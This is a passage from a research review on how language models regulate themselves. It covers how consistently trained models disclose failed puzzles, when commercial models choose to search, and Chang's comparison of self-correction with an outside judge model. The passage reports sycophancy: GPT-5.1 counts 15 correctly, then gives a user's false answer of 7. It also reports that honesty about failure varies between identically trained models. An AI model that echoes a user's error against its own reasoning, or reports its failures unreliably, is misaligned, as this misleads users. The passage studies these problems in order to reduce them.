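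They also tried penalising the model for drifting away from its starting behaviour on failed puzzles. This cut the standard deviation of the disclosure rate from 19 points to 9, but the model solved fewer puzzles. A 7-billion-parameter model became more consistent and solved slightly more. Smaller tests with Gemma and Phi models didn't show large variation. Still, a developer who tests one trained model can't assume that another model trained the same way will be equally honest.

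### Deciding when to search

Self-regulation can complement retrieval, since a model that can detect when it needs help can search less often and still find most of the facts it lacks. In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) tested whether commercial products already do this. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions about common knowledge and 200 about news from two days in November 2025, which they believed was after the models' training had ended.

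GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on about nine-tenths of the news questions and 1% of the common-knowledge questions. Search raised accuracy on the news questions from 37% to 83% for GPT-5 mini and from 24% to 83% for Grok. GPT-5 mini made about 185 searches for the 400 questions, less than half as many as it would have made by always searching. The extra searches would have improved its accuracy by almost nothing, because it answered 99% of the common-knowledge questions correctly from memory.

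Mistral Small seemed to detect gaps in its knowledge without using its search tool to fill them. It searched on only 20% of the news questions and was right on 38 of those 39. It didn't search on another 152, and it chose "not enough information" for 90 of these.

Part of this behaviour depends on wording. More than half of the news questions contained a year or a word such as "recent", but only one common-knowledge question did. GPT-5 mini searched on 98% of the news questions with such a cue and 82% of those without, so cues can't explain most of the difference in search rates between the two kinds of question. The test is also easy, because it contrasts textbook facts with news from only two days and leaves out obscure older facts that a model may or may not have learned, such as the title of Kalai's dissertation.

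Guo and colleagues tested their trained models on harder choices, using 500 questions from each of five sets. The model first answered from memory, and low confidence triggered a search and a second answer.

| System | Accuracy | Questions with a search |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, never searching | 25.9% | 0% |
| Untrained model, always searching | 28.4% | 100% |
| DRAGIN, an earlier method for searching when needed | 32.7% | 76.8% |
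| Model trained to mark doubt while reasoning | 40.9% | 61.4% |
| Model trained to state its confidence | 41.6% | 48.1% |

For every 100 questions, the last system avoided 52 searches but wrote 48 extra answers. This saves money only if the 52 searches would have cost more than the 48 answers.

Training probably improved more than the model's decisions about when to search. It may also have changed how well the model answered or used the documents. On Natural Questions, the model trained to state its confidence searched on 25% of questions and reached 52.4% accuracy, against 29.2% for the untrained model without search. For search alone to explain that gain, it would have had to turn wrong answers into right ones on nearly all of the searched questions. That seems unlikely, because giving the untrained model documents for every question lowered its accuracy. The paper doesn't include a comparison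 with the trained model searching every time, which would show how much the other changes contributed.

### What an outside judge adds

Better supervision is an alternative to better self-regulation. *Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* (Chang, 2026) compared the two on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of accuracy. Each maths problem came with a false hint from a user who claimed to have worked out the answer. In one case, GPT-5.1 correctly counted 15 integers whose squares are below 50, wrote that the user's answer of 7 was wrong, and then gave 7 as its final answer.

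Methods in which GPT-5.1 criticised and revised its own work reduced the rate at which it adopted false hints only from 11.4% to between 7.8% and 9.1%, even though the model had the right answer in its own text, which should have made self-correction easier. Chang's alternative uses a second model as a judge. The judge doesn't know the correct answer and checks only whether the final answer follows from the written reasoning. If it doesn't, the first model tries again, and after repeated failures it must solve the problem by writing a program.

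On 500 problems, this system never adopted a false hint, and accuracy rose from 84.2% to 90.5%. On the 100 longest problems, GPT-5.1 still adopted 3% to 4% of the false hints, down from 8%. The judge also rejected 12% of valid hints. Accuracy on the long problems was lower with a more capable judge, falling from 87% with GPT-3.5 to 79% with GPT-5.1, which rejected sound reasoning more often.

The outside judge did better than self-correction here, but Chang didn't give the two methods the same resources. The judged system could retry and switch to writing programs, which may account for some of its accuracy. The judge's success also depends on the kind of error. It could catch the answer of 7 because the reasoning above it gave 15. If a chatbot gets the title of Kalai's dissertation wrong, its reasoning will probably contain the same wrong title, and the judge will find no inconsistency unless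 it can check the catalogue.
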